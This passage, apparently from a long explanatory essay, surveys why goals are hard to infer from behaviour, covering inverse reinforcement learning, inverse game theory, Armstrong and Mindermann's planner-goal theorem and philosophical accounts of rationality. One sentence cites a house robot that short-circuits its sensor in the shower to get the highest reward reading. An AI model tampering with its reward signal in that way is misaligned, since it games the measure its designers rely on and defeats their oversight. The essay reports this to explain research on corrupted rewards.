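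The observer still cannot detect potential shaping, because the odds of choosing an option depend on its total value, including everything that follows from it, and Ann and Ben have the same totals. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes all the reward functions that lead to a given noisy strategy in a known environment, and shows that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can narrow them down. Within one environment, the observer is missing one number for each situation. A reward function has a number for each action in each situation, but if there are four actions, for example, their relative odds supply only three numbers. Choosing a potential for each situation accounts for exactly these missing numbers.

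Economists fill the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action. Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who studied people reading serialised fiction, assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero from then on, which let them work out what readers got from each episode. If an anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while the inferred rewards are wrong, so a good fit is no evidence that the anchor was right. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This always fits, but it explains the agent's actions only by assuming that the agent likes doing them.

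To use any of these methods, researchers also need to know what the agent believes. They usually assume that its beliefs match the true probabilities, but in a game with an obvious goal they can assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and inferred from where the players served how they thought each direction affected their chances. They attributed the servers' mistakes to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed accurate beliefs, they would have had to explain the same serves by some goal other than winning.

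### High stakes or careful play?

The measurement in the previous example relied on a temperature of 1. Odds of 3 to 1 fit a value gap of 1.1 at temperature 1 and a gap of 11 at temperature 10 equally well. As with the colleague on the stairs, the observer can't separate how much the agent cares from how carefully it chooses. Watching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the observer more certain of the odds.

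Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players are noisily rational and respond to each other's actual noisy play. The payoff of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features, which might be territory gained and pieces lost, and the observer wants to find both the weights and the temperature. They prove that, once the observer knows the overall size of the weights, the players' choice frequencies determine both if and only if two conditions hold:

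- The frequencies provide at least as many independent comparisons as there are weights (the rank condition).
- The players don't choose all their actions equally often (the non-uniformity condition).

The normalisation condition removes the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights in advance. The non-uniformity condition excludes the case in which the players' choices give the observer no information. It follows from the other two conditions, because if the weights aren't all zero and the comparisons are rich enough to reveal them, some action must be better than another.

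The rank condition is restrictive because two players with ten actions each provide at most 18 comparisons, nine per player, while a full payoff table has 100 entries. The observer can recover the table only by assuming that a few features explain it. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, reached the same condition for the easier problem where the observer knows the temperature. When the condition fails, both groups estimate a set of possible weights instead of a single answer.

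Virk and colleagues compared their method with the standard one, which has to assume a temperature. They used random games with ten actions per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and a true weight vector of length 1. They used 10,000 observations per game and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Method | Temperature | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues' | Estimated from play | 0.12 |
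| Standard | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard | 4 | 1.04 |

The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves all the weights, which gives an error of 0.5 for a vector of length 1, and assuming double the temperature doubles them, which gives an error of 1. The new method avoided these errors because the researchers had given it the correct length. It requires prior knowledge of the length instead of the temperature, which is useful if the observer knows the stakes better than the player's reliability.

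Given the wrong length, the method misestimated the temperature by the same factor, but its estimates of the weights' relative sizes stayed accurate. An observer can therefore learn from play that someone cares twice as much about territory as about pieces, but not how much they care about either.

### Recovering every payoff that fits

With two players, more is hidden from the observer. Suppose that Steven always steals on the television show where he and Sarah each choose to split or steal. However often Sarah plays, the observer can't learn from her choices how she ranks the two outcomes in which he splits. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with a small payoff table in which half of each player's entries are question marks. The observed behaviour remains an equilibrium whatever numbers replace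 the question marks.

Fu and colleagues also show how badly this can mislead. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for the same crossing and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight gains a little if the other swerves, but both lose heavily if they crash. The algorithm was given an equilibrium in which the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight. It inferred that the second driver likes going straight, with a reward of 0.267 against −0.233 for swerving, whatever the first driver does. These rewards fit the observed behavior, but they also imply that the second driver would go straight into an oncoming car. Nobody crashed in the data, so the algorithm had no evidence that the drivers wanted to avoid crashing.

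Kuleshov and Schrijvers describe all the payoffs that fit the players' strategies. As in Ng and Russell's condition, these are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, each requiring that a player wouldn't gain by switching from one action to another. Every further game with the same players adds inequalities and can shrink the set. For many common types of game, a computer can find a solution quickly, even though finding an equilibrium from known payoffs can be very hard, because the observer already has the strategies and only needs to check them. If the observer doesn't know the structure of the game either, such as which players affect one another, the problem becomes hard again.

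Someone watching real games sees only the players' moves and has to estimate their strategies from them. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) worked out how many rounds an observer needs to see to find the whole set of compatible payoffs to within a chosen margin of error. In their model, two players face each other repeatedly, each choosing at random according to fixed probabilities that form an equilibrium.

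If the players are perfect, no number of rounds is enough to recover the goal in general. Suppose the opponent always makes the same move and the player has two replies, A and B. If the player always chooses B, then B is at least as good as A and may be far better. If the player chooses A even once in a million rounds, the two must be equal, because a perfect player never chooses an inferior reply. After a thousand rounds without an A, the observer can't tell whether the player never chooses A or chooses it once in a million rounds, and so can't rule out either that B is far better or that the two are equal.

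Barbara and colleagues give two ways around this. One is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, about 300 rounds give the observer a 95% chance of seeing a particular action that a player does use. The observer then needs more rounds to estimate the frequencies, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many rounds.

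The alternative is to assume that the players are only approximately rational, each falling short of the best available payoff by at most a small amount α. A rare A could then be a tolerable lapse, so it no longer forces the two replies to be equal. For small margins of error, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to:

(number of actions + log(1/δ)) ÷ (ε² × α)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability that the error exceeds ε. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by ten, so the observer has to watch longer when the players are closer to perfect. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases.

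An observer who sees only moves can estimate the set of possible payoff tables more accurately by watching more rounds, but can't narrow it to one. Even after unlimited play, the set includes the table in which every payoff is zero. The observer also has to see the same players repeat the same strategies many times, which rarely happens in a game like Connect Four, where people improve with practice and most positions never come up twice.

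Auctions are an exception, and Fu and colleagues cite them as games where equilibrium behaviour identifies the players' payoffs under mild assumptions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a rational bidder offers exactly what the item is worth to her. Her bid is a sum of money, so a single choice can reveal how much she wants the item. A Connect Four player has at most seven columns to choose from, and dropping a disc in the centre doesn't show how much she wants to win.

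## What can be concluded if nothing is assumed about the player's rationality?

An observer who assumes nothing about how a player reasons can't learn anything about the player's goal, even from the player's whole strategy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this in two lines. The paper also argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, a claim that is more surprising and more disputed.

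### Splitting a strategy into a planner and a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer everything that watching could ever provide. The observer knows the player's strategy and how each move changes the situation, and so can already predict every move. What remains is to explain the strategy as the product of a goal and a planner, the function that turns goals into strategies. The planner contains all of the player's skill and all of the player's biases. If p is the planner, R the goal and π the strategy, the pair (p, R) is compatible with the strategy when:

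p(R) = π

For example, an expert Nim player's planner returns Bouton's normal strategy if the goal is to take the last counter, and Bouton's misère strategy if the goal is to avoid taking it.

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any strategy π and any goal R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever the goal. A player with this planner acts by rote, so its behavior is compatible with any goal. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce the strategy does so for at least one goal. Observing the strategy can therefore rule out planners that can't produce it, but it can't rule out any goals.

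A small example shows what this does to an observer who uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a player has one move to make, where A wins and B loses, and wants either to win or to lose. There are four possible planners:

| Planner | Move if the goal is to win | Move if the goal is to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A | B |
| Reversed | B | A |
| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |

The player chooses A. Four of the eight combinations of planner and goal are consistent with this choice, and in two of those four the player wants to win. An observer who initially considered all eight equally probable still considers winning and losing equally probable goals. An observer who initially gave the rational planner a 70% probability and each of the others 10% is now 80% sure that the player wants to win. The observers reach different conclusions from the same move only because they made different assumptions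 about planners.

In general, P(strategy | goal) is an average over planners, weighted by each planner's probability, so the observer can't calculate it without first supplying those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The political scientist Graham Allison made much the same point about governments decades earlier.

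The ambiguities Ng and Russell describe arise even when the observer knows that the player is perfect, and watching the player in other environments can reduce them. If nothing is assumed about the player's rationality, more environments may not help, because for any goal there is still a planner that would produce everything the player does.

### How badly a helper could do

Suppose the observer wants to help the player, and has to act without knowing the goal. The regret of an action plan, for a particular goal, is how far it falls short of the best plan for that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*:

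worst regret of any plan ≥ ½ × worst regret of the worst possible plan

Whatever the helper does, there is some goal for which its result is at least half as bad as the worst possible result for any goal.

Everitt and colleagues proved this for robots whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The proof pairs each goal with its reverse, so that an outcome worth r under one is worth 1 − r under the other. A plan's scores under the two goals always add up to the same total, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst available scores. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more.

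For instance, a guide has to take a silent visitor to either the lake or the café. One is worth 1 to the visitor and the other is worth 0. If the guide picks the lake, the regret is 0 if the visitor wanted the lake and 1 if the visitor wanted the café. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of ½ in both cases, and no plan has a lower worst case.

The bound covers only the worst case over every goal that can be written down. A guide who knows that most visitors prefer the lake will do well on average, but only by using prior odds on goals.

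### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any strategy whatever. They call them degenerate.

| Planner | Goal | What this implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed strategy for every goal | Everything is worth 0 | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the strategy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does |
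| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the strategy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Hates everything it does and always does it |

The first pair describes someone like the indifferent Nim player who had memorised Bouton's strategy and played it out of habit.

The greedy pair has a noisy counterpart, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust give this reward as an extreme case, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that it always fits a noisily rational agent. The probabilities of the actions in any situation add up to one, so the value of being in that situation is log 1, or zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one future situation to another and never needs to plan ahead.

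All three pairs predict the same behaviour, but they have very different implications for a helper. The first two imply that the player never makes a mistake, while the third implies that every move is a mistake. A helper who believed the third would try to stop the player from doing anything it normally does.

### The perfect blunderer

The third pair uses a trick that works on any pair. For each planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner −p, which does for each goal what p would do for the opposite goal:

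−p(R) = p(−R)

The goal −R gives every outcome the opposite score from R. Reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the strategy unchanged, because −p(−R) = p(R). So whenever an expert with some goal fits the observed moves, a player with the opposite goal who always makes the worst move for it fits them too.

In the earlier game of Nim, an expert at misère facing heaps of 1, 1 and 4 would take three counters. A perfect blunderer at normal Nim, who wants to take the last counter but always chooses the moves that prevent it, would do the same. The blunderer differs from someone who loses on purpose, because that person gets what they want. The blunderer isn't a weak player either, since only one of the six legal moves guarantees the unwanted result, and finding it takes as much calculation as expert play.

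The misère expert and the normal-play blunderer make the same move in every position, so the evidence ratio between them is always 1. In the earlier example, the observer considered two experts and a random mover, and became 96% sure that the player wanted the last counter. If the observer adds a reversed version of each expert and starts with all five equally probable, the probability that the player wants the last counter is just under 50%, and further games can never raise it above 50%. An observer who thinks blunderers are a thousand times rarer than experts can still be confident, but the games provide no evidence for that ratio.

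### Why simplicity may not settle it

When many explanations fit, observers usually prefer simple ones, which is how they reject "four in a row, except on the first of January". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its goal produces the strategy, and this takes only one short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the strategy. Adding a few instructions to that program, such as "return this strategy whatever the goal" and "every reward is zero", turns it into a degenerate pair. Degenerate pairs can therefore be about as short as any compatible pair.

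To make this precise, they call a programming language c-reasonable if these conversions, and the reversal of both signs, never add more than c bits to a program. They then prove two propositions about such languages:

- Each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair.
- Reversing both the planner and the goal changes the length of any compatible pair by at most c bits.

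Both proofs are short. The first takes the shortest compatible pair, extracts the strategy, and repackages it as a degenerate pair. By definition, this adds at most c bits.

Whether real programming languages are reasonable in this sense is a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are, because finding the largest number in a list or flipping a sign takes very little code. But someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the true explanation and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching languages changes the length of an explanation by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large.

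They also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the strategy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the goal or only the planner doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible goal and the greedy pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could get round this by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest. In a note on LessWrong, where Armstrong had published an earlier version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it was only suggestive about the complexity penalties that machine learning researchers use in practice.

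### Could the true explanation still be the shortest?

A preference for simplicity leads an observer astray only if the true explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They count an explanation as true if it matches human judgements about what the person wants and where the person is irrational.

There are three kinds of evidence that an accurate explanation of what a person wants and how they go about getting it would be long. First, it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the explanation would have to include why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, it depends on judgments about which people disagree. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour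 in systematically different ways, and in a 1974 study people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate what someone wants from how they pursue it.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this evidence shows only that the true explanation is long. A person's strategy is also long, and what matters is whether a program shorter than the true explanation could produce it. Perhaps the shortest program that produces the strategy applies the person's actual planner to the person's actual goal. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few extra instructions, so they would be slightly longer than the true explanation, and an observer who picked the shortest explanation would be right.

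Kokotajlo also thought that the argument proved too much, because it would apply to physics as well, and most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless there. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and the same construction produces absurd explanations of that kind. One starts with an empty universe and has a law that lists everything that happens next. Another puts the whole of history into the initial conditions and has a law that does nothing.

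Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and that predicting a person requires only the strategy. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes ascribing beliefs and desires to people to predict them from working out what they prefer to satisfy those preferences. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, which requires separating laws from initial conditions. If the law only lists what happened, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and one would conclude that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless.

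Armstrong's better argument was that the true explanation determines both the person's strategy and how far they fall short of their goal in each situation. That shortfall is a complicated function, while the degenerate pairs give the same trivial answer everywhere. Unless some short program can work out a person's biases from their strategy, the true explanation must be longer than the degenerate pairs. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show, since the shortest program for the strategy might already contain the biases. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity is not enough, partly because a better theory of the mind might not divide it into a planner and a goal.

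The result about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, although two explanations that are "about as short" can still differ greatly in probability. Simplicity priors typically halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if reversing the signs added ten bits, the blunderer would start out about a thousand times less probable than the expert. But which explanation is longer depends on the language they are written in, so a difference of a few bits isn't evidence about the player. Most languages can express "find the smallest value" as briefly as "find the largest", and in a language that had only the first, the blunderer could be the shorter explanation.

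### Alice's poker hand

A player who always makes the worst move for their goal is hard to take seriously, but an ordinary person's behaviour is just as ambiguous in Armstrong's poker example. If we assume the person holds a different belief, the opposite goal can explain the same behaviour, just as it can when we reverse the planner.

Alice is playing Texas hold'em against Bob and must call or fold to end the hand. The shared cards are 7, 10, 10, queen and king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may have the exact opposite goal in this hand because she wants to seduce Bob and thinks that letting him win a big hand would flatter him.

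| | Alice goes by the odds and expects to win | Alice goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Alice may call because she wants money and trusts the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence. If the observer is 90% sure that she goes by the odds, whatever her goal, her call is nine times as likely if she wants money as if she wants Bob to win. If the observer has no idea which she goes by, the call is equally likely under either goal, so it is no evidence about which one she has.

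As with the office lift, behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's preferences to someone who doesn't know its beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) explains that behaviour also doesn't reveal beliefs to someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences. Rawat and Rust cite several proofs that, without further restrictions, a strategy doesn't determine the agent's rewards, beliefs and patience together.

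Watching Alice for longer can't show what she wants unless we assume something about how humans work. In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, Armstrong accepts that longer observation would normally be enough, since an observer could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But it is possible for Alice to want Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility because no human we know is like that.

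### Asking the player or looking inside

Another response is to use what people say as evidence of their goals. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising instead of watching television" seems to describe both a goal and a failure to pursue it. But a complete strategy already includes what the player says in every situation, so the first theorem covers speech too. To use the remark as evidence, the observer must assume something about when people tell the truth. Alice, for example, has good reasons to lie about her attraction to Bob and about how she plays poker.

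A player's internal workings can give evidence about its goal that its strategy doesn't, because two programs can produce the same strategy in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but Alice seems to want money if she is running the first and to want Bob to win if she is running the second.

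This works only if the observer interprets the programs correctly. If the number the second program calculates is actually Alice's chance of losing, that program belongs to someone who wants money and is good at reading opponents. A programmer's labels might show what the number represents, but an observer studying a brain wouldn't have such labels.

Even correct labels may not be enough to identify an agent's goal. In an example on LessWrong, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until someone presses a switch, then keep pressing another button until someone presses the switch again. The same program fits three interpretations: the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch changes what it wants. Armstrong compares these to coercive brain surgery,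 release from annoying social obligations, and a change in what gives someone pleasure.

### What people assume about one another

People often agree about what someone else wants. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. For example, most people agree that being drunk makes someone less rational. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

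It is unclear how many such assumptions an observer needs. A commenter on LessWrong thought that a few obvious ones would help a lot. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and that alone seemed enough to reject the idea that he wanted the opposite of what he did. Armstrong replied that each such example eliminates some wrong goals but leaves many others, and that anyone who kept adding examples would end up specifying the right answer by hand. The sandwich example shows that one weak assumption, that people rarely want to stab themselves, is enough to rule out a perfect blunderer. It doesn't help with finer questions, such as whether someone who buys cigarettes wants to smoke.

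Armstrong hopes to find the assumptions by studying how people judge one another. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three sources of evidence: people's internal models of themselves and others, their regret and surprise when things don't turn out as they expected, and statements they make when they have little reason to lie. For example, a relaxed, sober person confiding in a computer is more likely to be honest than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office. A critic objected that extracting these assumptions from people is no easier than extracting their goals. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think either was impossible, and argued that the assumptions, once found, would apply to everybody.

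An observer who started with the wrong assumptions might find it hard to correct them. Armstrong imagines an alien anthropologist whose species is sincere only in public and under strong emotion, and who assumes that humans are the same. She sees people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and obey them, so she concludes that the praise is genuine. If a human takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she discounts the explanation because it was calm and private.

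## What justifies the assumption that an agent is rational?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who assumes nothing about an agent's reasoning can't rule out any goal. Most observers therefore assume that the agent is roughly rational, and philosophers have defended this assumption in three ways. Some hold that being broadly rational is part of having goals at all. Others treat the assumption as a tool, which is justified if it predicts what agents do. A third group regards it as a factual claim about a particular agent, which needs evidence and may be false. The choice between these views matters most when an agent does something that looks stupid, because the observer then has to decide whether to revise the goal or beliefs attributed to the agent, or the assumption of rationality itself.

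### Rationality as part of having a goal

The philosopher Donald Davidson approached the question through language. In his thought experiment of radical interpretation, an interpreter has to work out what a stranger's sentences mean without knowing what the stranger believes. Siantonas (2023) describes Davidson's example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet". The interpreter notices that Kurt accepts this sentence when it is raining nearby and rejects it otherwise, and infers that it means "it is raining". This inference works only if Kurt is usually right about whether it is raining. If he were usually wrong, the same pattern would suggest that the sentence means "it isn't raining".

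Davidson relied on the principle of charity, according to which an interpreter should take speakers to be right as often as possible. Siantonas finds two arguments for it in Davidson's work. One is that if something showed no tendency to be right, we would have no reason to treat it as having beliefs or saying anything. The other is that we can identify a person's mistakes only against a background of true beliefs. If someone wrongly says that there is milk in the fridge, we take her to be mistaken about the milk because we assume that she knows what a fridge is and that there is one in the house.

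Davidson argued that a person's reasons cause their actions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he also took ideas from opponents who thought that explaining an action meant fitting it into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. Avramides, a philosopher at Oxford, stresses that charity in Davidson's work "is not optional". An interpreter can't first find out what people believe and want and then check whether they are rational.

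Suppose a player behaves, in every game of Nim and in everything else she says and does, exactly like someone who wants to avoid taking the last counter. On Davidson's view, she does want to avoid it, and the observer has missed no hidden fact. If he is right, she could not instead be a perfect blunderer who is trying to take the last counter, a possibility that no amount of watching could rule out.

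The argument helps much less with a single game. Someone who makes good sense in the rest of her life can still have memorised the wrong strategy for Nim. Charity requires mistakes to be exceptions, but the observer can't use it to work out whether a particular move is one of them. Davidson accepted that some errors are intelligible, and later spoke of optimising agreement with the speaker instead of maximising it. But he was sometimes reluctant to attribute error. He suggested that nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat, because anyone so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas points out that the belief was reasonable before people had good evidence against it, and that Aristotle argued against named people who held it.

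Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), argued that having beliefs and goals can't require perfect rationality, because no physical being could achieve it. A perfectly rational agent would never hold inconsistent beliefs, but using a truth table to check whether 138 independent statements are consistent requires checking 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe. Cherniak proposed that an agent must make some of the appropriate inferences and take some of the appropriate actions, but need not make or take all of them.

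This condition is more believable, but it is too weak to determine P(choice | goal). An observer who knows only that a player does some of the sensible things can't say how probable a particular sensible move was. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) goes further and denies that explanations of behaviour must assume any rational standards. On this view, requirements such as consistent preferences belong to particular models of how people deliberate, and a better model might drop them.

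### Rationality as a tool for prediction

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, one would trace the electricity through the machine. From the design stance, one would follow its program, assuming nothing breaks down. Dennett thought the best machines of the time were already too complex for even their designers to use either method. The opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance and work out the most rational move given the rules, the machine's goals and any information or misinformation the machine had.

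Dennett thought it didn't matter whether a chess computer really wants to win. Its opponent makes the same prediction either way, and anyone who refuses to treat the machine as having goals will lose to it. He expected the intentional stance to work for animals and chess computers because both are fairly well designed, animals by natural selection and chess computers by programmers.

One of his examples shows what the stance adds to a record of past behaviour. A mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a rule about the mouse's movements implies that it will take four steps and poke empty air. An observer who thinks that the mouse wants food and believes the bar will provide it expects a fifth step.

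When a prediction fails, Dennett recommends first checking what the agent knew, since he may not have heard or may not speak English. The observer can also reconsider how much the agent cares about each of his goals. The observer questions the agent's rationality as a whole only after that, and in extreme cases gives up on the intentional stance and looks for regularities in how the agent responds. Dennett's example is an attendant managing a psychiatric patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant can predict this patient quite well, but not by asking what would be sensible for him to do.

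Predicting a chess computer's moves is easier than inferring a goal, because the rules of chess define what the computer is trying to achieve. If an agent's goal is unknown, the observer has to infer it together with the agent's beliefs. Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. His standing there suggests that he thinks it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry, and it suggests that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circularity by assuming that people in general have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

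That may be good enough for prediction, but it doesn't show that the inferred goal is correct. If prediction is the only test, convenience is the observer's only reason to describe the agent as an expert at misère play rather than a blunderer at normal play.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people don't respond to failed predictions in the order Dennett describes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes straight away that the boy isn't good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An observer who questioned the boy's information and goals before his arithmetic could easily take his error for dishonesty.

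Stich also doubts that natural selection guarantees rationality. Selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, which sometimes includes bad reasoning. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating one food may do well to avoid everything similar, provided there is plenty else to eat. Most of its resulting beliefs about which foods are poisonous could be false, but the rare true one might save its life.

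One compromise is to start from a perfectly rational agent and add particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory, until the model fits. Noisy rationality is a very simple version that uses a single number to represent all the agent's mistakes. Dennett was uneasy about building error into the definition of belief. He compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess. Weak players who make three illegal moves per game without noticing are still playing ordinary chess and breaking its rules, not a different game that allows them. He is right about the rules, but an observer who wants to infer the rules or the players' goals from their games still needs to know how often the players make mistakes.

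### Assuming that others are like us

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity, under which we interpret other people by analogy with ourselves. Siantonas retells his example of Paul, who arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul right would say he meant the philosopher in the garden. Grandy thought Paul was obviously talking about the man in front of him and had made a mistake, since we would have done the same in his place.

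Grandy defended the principle on practical grounds, because we interpret people largely to predict what they will do, and our best evidence about how beliefs and desires fit together comes from our own. Stich similarly argues that we measure others against ourselves rather than an ideal. This explains why we easily accept a child's bad arithmetic but struggle to understand someone whose mistakes we can't imagine making.

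Stich's example of two factory workers shows how this affects the goals we infer. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied that there was danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He sees the light, remembers the instruction, and does nothing. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew, but we don't suspect Oscar of wanting an explosion, because we would have missed the danger too. If Otto says that evacuating the building never occurred to him, we start to wonder whether he had a sinister motive.

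The likelihood in Bayes' rule, P(inaction | wants to prevent an explosion), is close to one for Oscar and close to zero for Otto. The principle of charity doesn't justify this difference, because a perfectly rational agent would have made neither mistake. The principle of humanity does, because it takes into account what we know about which mistakes are easy to make.

The principle works only to the extent that the agent resembles the observer. Infants already expect other people to act efficiently, so such assumptions evidently come naturally to us, but that doesn't make them true of every agent. Stich accepts that his account leaves us unable to interpret very alien minds. Dennett thought we could ascribe beliefs and desires even to creatures on another planet, if natural selection had shaped them, by working out what they need to survive. But we may have no idea which mistakes such creatures,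 or an unfamiliar chess program, would easily make.

### Rationality as a fact about the agent

In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers argued about whether historians explain actions in the same way that scientists explain events. William Dray held that a historian explains an action by showing that it was the right thing to do, given the agent's situation. Carl Hempel replied that this leaves out a step. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out their two patterns of explanation, where A is the agent, C the kind of situation and x the action:

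| Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|
| A was in a situation of kind C. | A was in a situation of kind C. |
| In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x. | A was a rational agent at the time. |
| | Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x. |
| Therefore, A did x. | Therefore, A did x. |

Hempel objected that Dray's second line states a norm. It tells us what A should have done, and people often don't do what they should. In a game of Nim with heaps of 1, 1 and 4, taking four counters is the right move for anyone who wants to take the last counter. That was already true before the player moved, when the player could still have done something else. A random mover might also have taken four, but not because the move was good. To explain why the player took four, we have to add that this player tends to find and make good moves.

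Hempel's extra premise is a factual claim that an observer can get wrong. The word "probably" in the next line also allows for error, as noisy rationality does. Goal inference uses the same premises in reverse. The observer sees x and asks which goal would have made x the rational thing to do, so the inferred goal is only as reliable as the claim that the agent was rational at the time.

The evidence for that claim shouldn't come only from the action it helps to explain. It is circular to call the player rational because she took four and then say she took four because she was rational. The earlier Nim game largely avoided this problem because the player's first move was evidence of skill but not of either goal, so the observer could use it to interpret her second move. The observer still had to assume that the player wasn't a perfect blunderer.

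Dagfinn Føllesdal's 1982 paper on the status of rationality assumptions combines parts of Davidson's and Hempel's positions. Føllesdal agreed that we need to assume some rationality to explain actions. But he rejected the policy of attributing to a person whatever beliefs and values make them look as rational as possible, because people are often irrational. He thought people do have a second-order disposition towards rationality, meaning that they tend to correct their mistakes when someone points them out in terms they understand.

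An observer can test for this disposition by explaining a mistake and watching what the person does next. If a Nim player stops taking four counters when someone explains the misère strategy, the earlier moves were probably mistakes. If she understands the explanation but keeps taking four, she probably wants the last counter. The test requires an agent who can follow an explanation and has no reason to pretend, so it doesn't work on animals or people who have died.

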